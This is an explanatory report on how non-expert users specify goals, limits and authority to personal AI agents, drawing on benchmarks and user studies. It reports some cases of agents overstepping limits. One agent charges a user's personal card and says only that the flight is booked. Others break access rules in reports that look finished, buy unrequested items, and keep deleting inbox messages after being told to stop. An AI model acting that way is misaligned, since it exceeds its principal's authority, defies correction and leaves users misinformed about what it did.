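# How non-expert users specify their intentions to AI agents that act on their behalf

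## From what a person wants to what an agent does

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person as well as answering their questions. It may order groceries, book a flight, write to a landlord or haggle with an insurer. In January 2025 OpenAI released an early example, Operator, which used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model surrounded by software that lets it break a goal into steps, store information and use outside tools such as search engines.

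The principal, a term from law and economics, is the person the agent acts for. The intention is what the principal wants to happen, including wishes the principal has never put into words. The instruction is the words the principal gives the agent. The specification is everything the agent works from: the goal, background, limits, trade-offs, authority to act, and when to stop or ask.

An agent can follow a person's instruction exactly and still do something the person doesn't want. In a hypothetical case, a landlord has withheld a former tenant's $1,200 deposit. The tenant would accept $900 if it came quickly, needs a good reference from the same landlord, and will spend at most $50 to get the money back. The tenant tells a personal agent only to "get my deposit back from my landlord". The agent could pay $75 to file a court claim and recover all $1,200, but lose the tenant the reference.

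Meaning can be lost when the agent elicits the user's intention, interprets the instruction, or relays the user's wishes to someone else.

Eliciting means drawing out what the principal wants through questions, examples or choices. The principal may not yet have a complete intention to draw out. Long and Chilton (2026) point out in *SPEAR* that people often learn what they want only when they see what a system produces, and change their goals as they go. Our invented tenant may have had no figure below $1,200 in mind until somebody asked whether a smaller sum this week would do.

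Interpreting means turning the person's words into a plan. Long and Chilton give the example of a traveller who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to Washington. The agent has to decide what price is affordable and which airport and time are convenient, and it may get any of these wrong.

Relaying begins when the agent passes the principal's wishes on to a landlord, a lawyer or another piece of software. The agent in the invented example might know all about the reference and still send a colder letter than the tenant would have written. Longer chains make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this risk when a task passes from one agent to a second and then a third. A small mismatch with the original intent can pass down the whole chain, because each agent complies with any request that does not trigger a safety rule.

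### Why acting is riskier than answering

When a chatbot misunderstands what the tenant wants, it writes a bad letter, but the tenant can read and correct it before the landlord sees it. A personal agent may send the letter before the tenant has read it.

Kolt draws the same contrast with phishing. A chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign, while an agent can run one. Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by whether anyone can undo them, and want tighter control over sending an email, which is irreversible, than over drafting it. The worry goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* about machines that act too quickly and irreversibly for us to interrupt. He argued that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really desire. A deposit dispute moves slowly, but a threat to sue can't be unsent and could lose the tenant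 a reference.

An agent can complete a task and still misread what the user wanted. Long and Chilton imagine a user who asks an agent to book a conference flight. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's saved personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays, and the user has no reason to check which account was charged.

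People hand over this kind of choice without quite meaning to. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), vague instructions give an agent considerable authority over how to do a task. Complex tasks are presumably the ones people most want to delegate, but *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) finds that users tend to reduce their intent to a brief prompt, and that the gap between what they mean and how the agent interprets it widens as tasks grow more complex.

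### Why no instruction is complete

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), which they call the principal-agent problem. The agent knows things the principal does not, and may want something different. For example, a job candidate knows more than the employer about their own competence, and after hiring them, the employer may struggle to tell whether their work is good.

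When agents are human, self-interest causes most of the harm. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but notes that profit-making companies build them and that users may be unaware of the resulting conflicts. Even an AI agent with no such conflict and perfect loyalty to the tenant would have only seven words to go on.

The theory of incomplete contracts applies here. A complete contract would specify what the agent should get for every action in every possible state of the world, so that the agent always did best by serving the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why nobody can write one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking each one through and writing it down takes more effort than it is worth. Some things are hard to describe clearly or impossible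 to verify afterwards. Even seemingly complete contracts have gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday, but the contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that reward functions, the scoring rules designers use to train a machine, will routinely and unavoidably miss something people care about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. Kolt applies it to users' instructions, arguing that because these are inevitably incomplete, the agent has to interpret them and use discretion, a situation for which agency law has long had rules. The tenant never decided to give the agent discretion over the letter's tone, but the agent has to choose one because the instruction didn't specify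 it.

People still manage with incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example to explain how. A worker is paid per box to carry boxes across a room, and a vase turns up in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things to every such agreement. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will ignore the vase.

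In 2018 that was a hard case for a machine. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, wages and good manners, and would very likely steer around the vase. But this general knowledge covers only the terms that almost anybody would take for granted, such as not forging a receipt to win the deposit back. The $900, the $50 and the need for a reference are facts about one (invented) tenant, so the agent has to get them from the tenant or from something the tenant has left behind. *AM-Bench* (2026) finds that agents comply less with constraints that are unclear.

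A short instruction need not be a mistake, though. Contract theorists also describe cases in which the parties could write more but sensibly don't, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Similarly, the tenant might reasonably leave the question of a lower figure until the landlord has replied, provided the agent comes back to ask.

### Forty years of gulfs and assistants

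Researchers studied the distance between what people want and what a machine needs from them long before language models. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, explained it with bathroom taps. A bather cares about the water's temperature and flow rate, but the two taps control the amounts of hot and cold water, so the bather has to translate. Norman called the distance from a person's goals to the physical system the gulf of execution, and the distance back, from the system's state to a judgment about whether it meets the goal, the gulf of evaluation. (He used "intention" more narrowly than this report does, for the decision to act towards a goal.) He credited the image of a gulf to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

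Delay widens the gulf of evaluation. Norman's refrigerator had two interacting dials and needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, and by then the user had forgotten what they had done. A deposit dispute can take weeks to resolve.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) compares two ways of closing the gulfs. In one, the user and the system hold a conversation about a world the user cannot see. In the other, the screen shows the objects and the user acts on them directly, for example by dragging a file into a folder. Ben Shneiderman had already named this second way direct manipulation, and he wanted each step to be small, quick and reversible, with its effect visible immediately. A personal agent that takes typed requests returns to the conversation, and the world the user cannot see now includes other people, such as the tenant's landlord. Typing does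 let the tenant state a condition that has no button, such as "$900 if it's quick", but the tenant has to think of it first.

The idea of software that acts for its user is nearly as old. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) traces it through the "interface agents" of the 1990s, which were meant to issue commands on a person's behalf, and the debate over them between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes. Eric Horvitz sought a middle way in which person and program share the initiative, and recognized that a program can annoy people by asking too many questions or lose their trust by guessing too often. Microsoft's Clippy, which used rules to infer what the user wanted, became the standard cautionary example. These systems could perform only a narrow range of actions. As *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) notes, users can now state outcomes, preferences and constraints that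 match no plan a designer wrote in advance, so the system often has no list to check a request against.

Two related pieces of work came out just before the current products. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how people without technical training write prompts for language models, and likened the activity to programming in natural language. In November 2024, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues published *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, which sets out twelve things that are hard to communicate between people and agents. A user has to tell the agent what to achieve, which preferences to respect and what to do differently next time. The user also needs to learn from the agent what it can do, what it is about to do and what side effects it has had. Bansal and colleagues hoped such exchanges would catch misunderstandings before the agent took an irrevocable step.

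### Two ways of not being an expert

Hutchins and colleagues remarked that direct manipulation requires expertise in the task but very little knowledge of computers. The term "non-expert" can refer to a lack of either kind of knowledge. A principal may not know what the agent can do, or may not know the field the task belongs to.

People who don't know what an agent can do misjudge how much to tell it. Our invented tenant might paste in the whole lease when the agent could have found it in the tenant's email, or might not forbid sending a letter because the tenant didn't realize the agent could send one. In these cases, the tenant has the missing information and would give it if asked. An agent that shows its plan before acting, or says what it can do, could prevent most of these misjudgments.

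Asking questions helps less when the user does not know the field. Suppose local law sets a deadline for landlords to return deposits, with a penalty for missing it. A tenant who has never heard of the deadline will not mention the date of moving out and cannot usefully answer "Do you wish to claim the penalty?" until the agent explains the rule. The tenant also cannot easily check the agent's letter, since a letter that cites the wrong rule looks much like one that cites the right rule.

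Both difficulties appear in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026). Three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions, and their high-level prompts left key decisions to the agent. Participants were also often unsure what to question in the finished work.

### What happened when people tried the products

Shome and colleagues give the fullest account of newcomers using commercial agents. They first examined how companies marketed 102 "AI agent" products, excluding those for specialists, and found three kinds of promise: to operate other software for the user (orchestration), to produce documents such as slides or websites (creation), and to find and digest information (insight). They counted information retrieval in 98 products, automation in 36 and direct control of an interface in 18. Much of what companies sold as an agent in 2025 was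 thus closer to a research assistant than to a tool that would write to a landlord for the user.

They then tested Operator and a rival called Manus with 31 people who had never used an agent. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Most did reasonably well and liked the products, and usability scores were mostly good to excellent. However, the researchers had picked tasks they knew to be doable, and they suspect that novelty helped.

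The trouble lay in how people and agents worked together, and Shome and colleagues sort it into five barriers.

The first problem was that participants could not tell what the agents could do. Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others worked hard on a long opening prompt, convinced that the outcome depended entirely on it. The researchers call this hesitation "prompt gambling".

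Agents also made decisions that users did not yet trust them to make. One participant complained that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or what view they wanted from the room. Participants also differed in how closely they wanted to be involved, but the agents mostly acted as if they wanted almost no involvement. One participant asked for slides about bats and got a series of photographs with barely any text. The slides might have suited a bat expert, but this participant did not know enough to give the talk from them.

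Manus produced logs faster than people could read them, and people struggled to write down what they wanted. Several wanted to choose their own flights because they could not put into instructions how air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another. One participant described how gaps in communication arise: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

The last barrier was that agents failed to recognise their own limits. They kept repeating steps without making progress on websites they could not operate, and 14 of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error.

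Some of this has surely dated. Operator no longer exists as a separate product, and later models probably freeze less often on web pages. The problem of unspoken wishes depends less on the model, because someone still has to tell a better one about the beds. The participants were also a favourable sample, since all were in the United States, most were graduates, and most used generative AI daily. Shome and colleagues chose familiar tasks so that failures would come from using the agent rather than from not knowing the subject. Their results therefore apply mainly to people who know the subject but not the agent, whereas the invented tenant doesn't know the law on deposits either.

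## What a usable specification contains

Several research groups have listed what a person needs to tell an agent. *AM-Bench* lists goal, context and constraints. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company. Their list has four headings because it separates inputs, such as files, from background knowledge. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, has seven, including authority, success criteria and timing. None of these lists has a heading for trade-offs, although the invented tenant's problem is largely a trade-off between money, speed and a reference.

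With unlimited patience and some advice, the invented tenant might have written this:

| Part | What the invented tenant would say | What "get my deposit back from my landlord" supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | $1,200 in my bank account | The deposit, but no amount and no test of when the job is done |
| Context | The landlord of my old flat, which I left in March. The lease and our messages are in my email | "My landlord" |
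| Constraints | Spend at most $50. Don't threaten to sue | Nothing |
| Trade-offs | I'd take $900 if it came within two weeks. The reference matters more to me than the last $300 | Nothing |
| Authority | You may read my email and write to the landlord. Only I accept offers or file claims | Nothing |
| Evidence | Use the lease, my dated photos and the current law from an official website | Nothing |
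| Stopping or asking | Stop when the money arrives. Ask me if the landlord offers less than $900 or says I damaged something | Nothing |

A goal needs an outcome and a way to tell that it has happened. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "notify the customer" might mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. Similarly, an agent told to "get my deposit back" might stop after sending a letter or after the landlord promises to pay, even though the tenant hasn't received the $1,200.

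Context identifies the people, documents and events the task concerns. The tenant has moved, so "my landlord" could mean the old landlord or the new one. A careful agent could probably work out from old emails who holds the money, but an agent that found only the latest lease might write to the wrong person.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm vague instructions do. They gave coding agents 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a software project, and worded each job 32 ways. When the instruction named the exact object, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the reference was vaguest and fitted several objects, that fell to 8.6%. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the same figure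 from 50.9% to 29.4%.

A constraint is a limit the agent must not cross, however much it would gain, while a trade-off is how much of one thing the person would give up for another. The two are easy to confuse. The tenant's $50 limit looks like a constraint, but a tenant who wrote "$50 at most" may have been thinking of postage. If the reference were not at stake, paying $75 to recover $1,200 would leave $1,125, which is $225 more than a quick $900, and the tenant might happily pay the $75 after learning this.

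Some background information implies a constraint but barely changes what agents do. Ji and colleagues tried wording that placed the same job on a shared, live system, where a mistake would affect other people and nobody could undo it. Agents acted in 64.0% of runs with this wording and 65.5% without it. So the tenant probably should not rely on "I need a reference from her" to keep an agent polite, and should add "so don't threaten to sue".

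Authority covers what the agent may do without checking with the person. The tenant might be content with $900 but still want to accept it personally. Payment mandates, which record what an agent may spend, are one way to write authority down. Evidence covers what the agent may rely on, and most people probably wouldn't think to mention it. It matters here because tenancy law varies by place and changes over time. A tenant who doesn't know the law can still ask the agent to use an official source and show the rule it found.

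### What happens when a part is missing

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, tests what happens when an agent lacks one of these parts. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include scheduling a meeting, filtering bank transactions and repairing a broken software installation. Each task has a full version and six damaged ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing.

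In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location. In another task, the agent must compile a sales report. The full version identifies the authoritative source, the ambiguous version refers to "available" sources, and the version with missing context also omits how to submit the report.

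The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context), three times on every version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and agents that asked questions got no answer.

Each run received separate scores for completion and compliance. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full version, such as a ban on opening private records. A run counted as a success only if it was both complete and compliant.

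| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents neither finished the task nor broke a rule in 80.0% of runs. That is annoying, but the person can see that the work isn't done and try again. When the context was unclear, agents also failed to finish most tasks, and they processed about 69% more text than agents with full information, probably because they were searching through possible sources.

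When constraints were missing, by contrast, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full information, but they broke at least one of the original rules in every task they finished.

This matters because the work can look finished even when the agent has broken a rule. In one task, agents had to turn website logs into a report. One model, run in two harnesses with full or ambiguous constraints, produced twelve byte-identical reports. Five of the runs had broken an access rule, but nobody could have identified them from the reports. Similarly, the invented tenant might receive the $1,200 and never learn that the agent had sent the landlord a private medical letter to explain a late cleaning.

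The zero is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers graded agents on rules that nobody had told them. In the full version of the meeting task, the agent must not open certain profiles and validation files. For the version with missing constraints, the researchers removed this ban and the warnings in the tool descriptions, and told the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was arguably following its instructions.

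Removing a detail from a request can leave a different task that is still clear. If someone changes "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users", returning everyone is the right answer. Pu and colleagues tried to screen such cases out of their benchmark by discarding those in which agents consistently completed the new task. *AM-Bench* keeps the original task as the standard, which is reasonable for measuring what the user loses but less so for judging the agent.

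The ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because the agent still has a rule to apply. In the meeting task, the request prohibits retrieving "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of the submission process. The success rate across all tasks with ambiguous constraints was 33.7%, less than half the rate with full information. Agents violated a constraint in more than half of the tasks they finished. This test is still somewhat unfair to the agents, since the descriptions hide what makes the files secret. But personal agents will also encounter misleading labels, and a user's instruction such as "don't share anything too private" is about as ambiguous as the rule in the meeting task.

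A stronger model would not have solved the problem. None of the 20 pairings of model and harness succeeded even once when constraints were missing. The two GPT models succeeded most often with full information but least often, on average, across the six damaged versions.

It is less clear whether vague information is better than none. In *AM-Bench*, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did for all three parts. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" could be especially troublesome because agents confidently made wrong assumptions, whereas they sometimes noticed when information was missing entirely. The results may differ partly because Pu and colleagues ran many of their tests with a simulated user who could supply the missing fact, which makes a gap less harmful if the agent notices it.

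### Turning a request into a typed object

Armesto and Kolb propose turning a person's request into a typed intent object, a record with named fields that software can read and check. In their example, the system converts a business traveller's request, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting," into four groups of fields, which they call contracts.

- The semantic contract covers what the request means. It identifies the traveller and the booking, and requires arrival before the meeting and the same cabin unless someone approves a change. If the meeting time is missing, the agent has to ask.
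- The evidentiary contract lists what the agent may rely on: the current booking, the current version of the company's travel policy, and airline availability less than 15 minutes old.
- The procedural contract sets out the steps. The agent retrieves the booking, checks the policy, searches for alternatives and holds a fare if it has permission. If something goes wrong, it releases the fare.
- The institutional contract covers authority. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise it has to refer the decision to a person.

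Together these contracts define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions the agent may take by itself. An action is inside the envelope only if it satisfies all four. Software often can't be certain of that, so Armesto and Kolb add a version with probabilities. The agent may take an action *a* only if

P(*a* satisfies all four contracts) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

R(*a*) measures how serious the action *a* is, and α is the confidence required to take it, which stays the same or rises as seriousness increases. Buying a ticket is more serious than holding a fare, so it would need at least as much confidence.

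Armesto and Kolb also observe that an agent can have permission for each step but not for the whole sequence. In the hypothetical tenant example, the agent might spend $30 on certified post and another $30 on copies. Each payment is under the $50 limit, but the $60 total exceeds it.

The main advantage of a specification with set fields is that, unlike an ordinary prompt, it shows what the user left out. The tenant's original instruction would leave the fields for spending, authority and evidence empty, so software could require the agent to ask before acting.

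Armesto and Kolb propose a framework and report no new data. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two systems they cite as examples of the approach. Business travel is also an easy case, because a company has usually written a travel policy and appointed someone to approve exceptions. Much of the object can therefore come from existing documents, whereas the tenant has no deposit-recovery policy to copy.

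### Could a layperson write or check one?

Armesto and Kolb print the travel object in a notation that resembles computer code, which few laypeople would write. A simple form is more realistic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a form that covered only authority. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

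Before the day began, one group of 35 people set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All 35 completed the form, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they usually approved it (133 times out of 199). In total, they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in a group that had no rules and approved or rejected every action individually.

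The money was imaginary and the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so people with their own money at stake might choose differently. Still, people may be able to complete a form that leaves most decisions for later, and someone who sees it filled in might assume it has settled more than it has.

Checking a specification that somebody else has written sounds easier than writing one. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could check formal specifications for robots playing capture the flag. The 62 participants, most of whom had little familiarity with formal methods, judged whether a set of rules would guarantee that the blue team won. Each participant saw a mix of rules presented as logical formulas, English text and decision trees.

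Average accuracy was 45%, with three possible answers to each question. People tended to approve the rules, so they did well on valid ones and badly on ones that could let blue lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English did not reliably help.

These rules were much harder to follow than "fare increase no more than $200". Most people could surely check a line like that, but they would have more trouble working out what several lines permit together or noticing that one is missing. For example, a tenant who can confirm the number in "maximum spend: $50" may not notice that no field mentions the reference.

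It might be better for the agent to write the specification and for the person to correct it. *How Systems Treat Intent* proposes that a system show users what it thinks they want, let them edit that directly, and apply the correction to everything it does afterwards. A tenant whose agent is writing letters to recover money could then change "recover the full amount" to "accept $900 if it's quick" once, without correcting every letter. Existing systems rarely offer a specification that users can edit this way.

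*LAP* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for laboratory instruments. A goal in ordinary language becomes a proposed task with specific settings. The research agent that requested the task inspects and confirms the proposal before anything happens, and the instrument's software checks the settings against its limits again. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* adds the precaution of keeping the original request unchanged and saving each new interpretation as a separate version. If the agent's summary drifted from what the tenant asked for, the tenant could still compare it with the original seven-word request.

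### Templates or plain language

The best argument for a template is that software can enforce it. If the tenant enters a $50 spending limit in a field connected to a payment system, the system can refuse a $75 court fee regardless of what the model concludes. A sentence in a prompt works only if the model interprets it correctly and keeps following it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A template also reminds people to include things they would otherwise forget, and they can reuse it for the next task.

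In plain language, users can give the reason for a limit along with the limit itself. A tenant who writes "Don't sour things with her, she still has to write my reference" gives the agent guidance on tone, timing and threats, and a reason it can apply to situations the tenant hasn't imagined. A standard debt recovery form is unlikely to have a field for the debtor's goodwill. People can also start typing immediately, whereas a long form may put them off or encourage them to click through it.

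Models can also fill in much of what people leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, compiled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice, and checked how often models met the ones that a prompt didn't mention. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The tenant's willingness to take $900 is also conditional, since it depends on speed.

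Yang and colleagues also found that specifying everything can make results worse. As they increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19, models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by as much as 19%. The models of late 2026 probably handle long lists better, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a 40-field template would be twice as good as a 20-field one, even if someone were willing to complete it.

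Fields and sentences suit different parts of the specification. Limits on money, permission to send messages and the points at which the agent must ask are short, important to get right and easy for software to enforce, so they belong in fields. Reasons, trade-offs and relationships are better in sentences. A sensible design would let the tenant talk normally, then show them four or five lines to confirm. The studies here support parts of this design, but none tested all of it with laypeople on a real errand.

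### What to say first

Most people won't provide seven parts. *AM-Bench* recommends stating constraints first, then the required result, then the inputs the agent needs. Constraints come first because agents rarely ask about them and can break one and keep working. The researchers derived this order from their results but did not test whether users who follow it do better. Ji and colleagues instead recommend naming the exact thing the agent should act on, which they describe as the easiest way for a user to influence the outcome.

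The two recommendations fit together fairly well, since almost any instruction already contains some kind of goal. The tenant's did. What people need to add is whatever the agent can't find out for itself, starting with the mistakes they would notice too late. For the invented tenant, that might be:

"Get my $1,200 deposit back from Dana Cole, who was my landlord until March. Don't threaten her or mention court, because I need a reference from her. Ask me before you spend anything or agree to an amount."

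This leaves out the $900, but the last sentence leaves the decision to the tenant when the landlord makes an offer. A tenant willing to write only two sentences could keep the first and add "Ask me before you send, spend or agree to anything." That would also let the tenant stop a threatening letter, provided they read it before approving it, but the agent would interrupt them more often.

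## What laypeople say and what they leave out

People can follow advice about what to tell an agent only if they know which facts matter. Medicine is a good area for testing this because doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of an illness and asked what they would do.

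Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants read a scenario written as if it were happening to them, chose one of five responses from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

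When tested alone with the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was about as good at choosing a response as the people with a model, and significantly better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the people with a model had named a condition, about 47% of the control group would have.

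Exam results were a poor predictor of this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using it scored below 20%.

### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
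|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average drop is about 26 percentage points, and much of it seems to come from information people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did.

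These participants had just read a full written description of the case. Someone who is actually ill has no such text to copy from, but they can feel the pain and have more reason to describe it carefully.

The models made mistakes too. Two of them focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

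More information was lost after the model replied. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one. So in about half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the person left it out of their final answer.

Participants had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

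A personal agent avoids some of this second loss because it can act on its conclusion without waiting for the person to adopt it. That would not have helped much here, since about two thirds of the models' suggestions were wrong and the person could not have rejected them. The loss also recurs whenever an agent offers a choice. If an agent offered the invented tenant a letter, mediation or a court claim, the tenant might well pick the claim and lose the reference.

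### Do newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would benefit.

Several teams have since tested whether it helps for the model to interview the person first, as a doctor would. Models don't reliably do this by default. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent three current models four scripted complaints in everyday language, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also asked useful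 questions, but often below the advice, where a sick person might not read them.

A short instruction to ask questions first cut the 9 to zero, but the models still didn't always ask the right questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be an emergency. Hua and colleagues reran this case with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction. In the three runs with it, the diabetes didn't come up until the patient volunteered the missed dose. The test was tiny and involved no human patients, but it shows that a model can ask questions and still miss the most important fact.

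Interviews did help real people in a much larger trial. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead, and the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. For users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers counted the agent as accurate if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The interviewing agents were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one.

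Which questions the agents asked mattered less. Agents that followed a doctor's standard list were right in 77.51% of cases, and agents that chose their own questions were right in 72.07%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested an interviewing agent in a Boston clinic. The agent questioned 100 patients before their urgent care appointments, then summarized what it had understood and invited corrections before offering possible diagnoses. Its list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the study had no comparison group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

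These two studies scored the agent's list, so they give evidence on whether the person's information reached the model. They didn't measure whether the person came away with the right answer, which is the step where Bean's participants lost the most.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, address that question more directly. They compared two ways of prompting the same model to help 802 adults prepare for a doctor's visit. One prompt made the model gather context and follow set steps, and the other gave it almost no guidance. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the others. Patients also felt prepared more often after the structured version (73.8% against 57.0%).

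Clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a patient's sense of being ready is poor evidence that they are. With either prompt, about 42% of conversations ended before the preparation was complete.

Google researchers helped run all three studies with real patients, which tested Google's own models. The case for interviewing first still looks fairly strong, since two of the studies were randomized and their results agree. It is weaker for a personal agent outside medicine, because doctors have a well-tested routine for taking a history, and an agent trying to recover a deposit would need an equivalent routine for tenancy disputes.

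### Why people leave things out

The simplest reason people leave out information is that they don't know what is relevant. The University of Oxford (2026), in its account of Bean's study, reports that participants often did not know what information the models needed. Doctors expect this, so they ask about medicines and recent travel even when a patient comes in about a sore leg. A tenant might describe an argument with the landlord at length but never mention the inspection report they both signed on moving day, because it seemed like a formality.

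People may also know the relevant fact but lack the field's word for it. The diabetic patient in Hua's script says "sugar problem" and "my shot". Current models can translate these phrases, and did so here. Other everyday phrases are harder to interpret. When a scripted patient with stomach pain planned "to drink and sleep", one model took "drink" to mean water and recommended small sips.

Bean and colleagues point out that models are sensitive to small variations in what people type, and a layperson can't know which words will affect the response. Many tenancy rules distinguish damage from ordinary wear and tear. If the invented tenant writes "I damaged the carpet" about a patch that faded in the sun, the agent may concede money that the tenant doesn't owe.

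People leave out some facts because they seem too obvious to mention. In one conversation from Bean's study, the model recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency line. The participant had probably never thought to say which country they were in, since another person can usually tell.

The way a question is phrased can also exclude information. Several of Bean's participants mostly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite the model to discuss stress. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, found incomplete context and leading questions in 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, so people also do this outside experiments. They warn that leading questions can push a model towards agreeing with the user. A tenant who asks "Can I sue her?" will learn about suing,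 when it would have been better to ask how to get the money without a fight.

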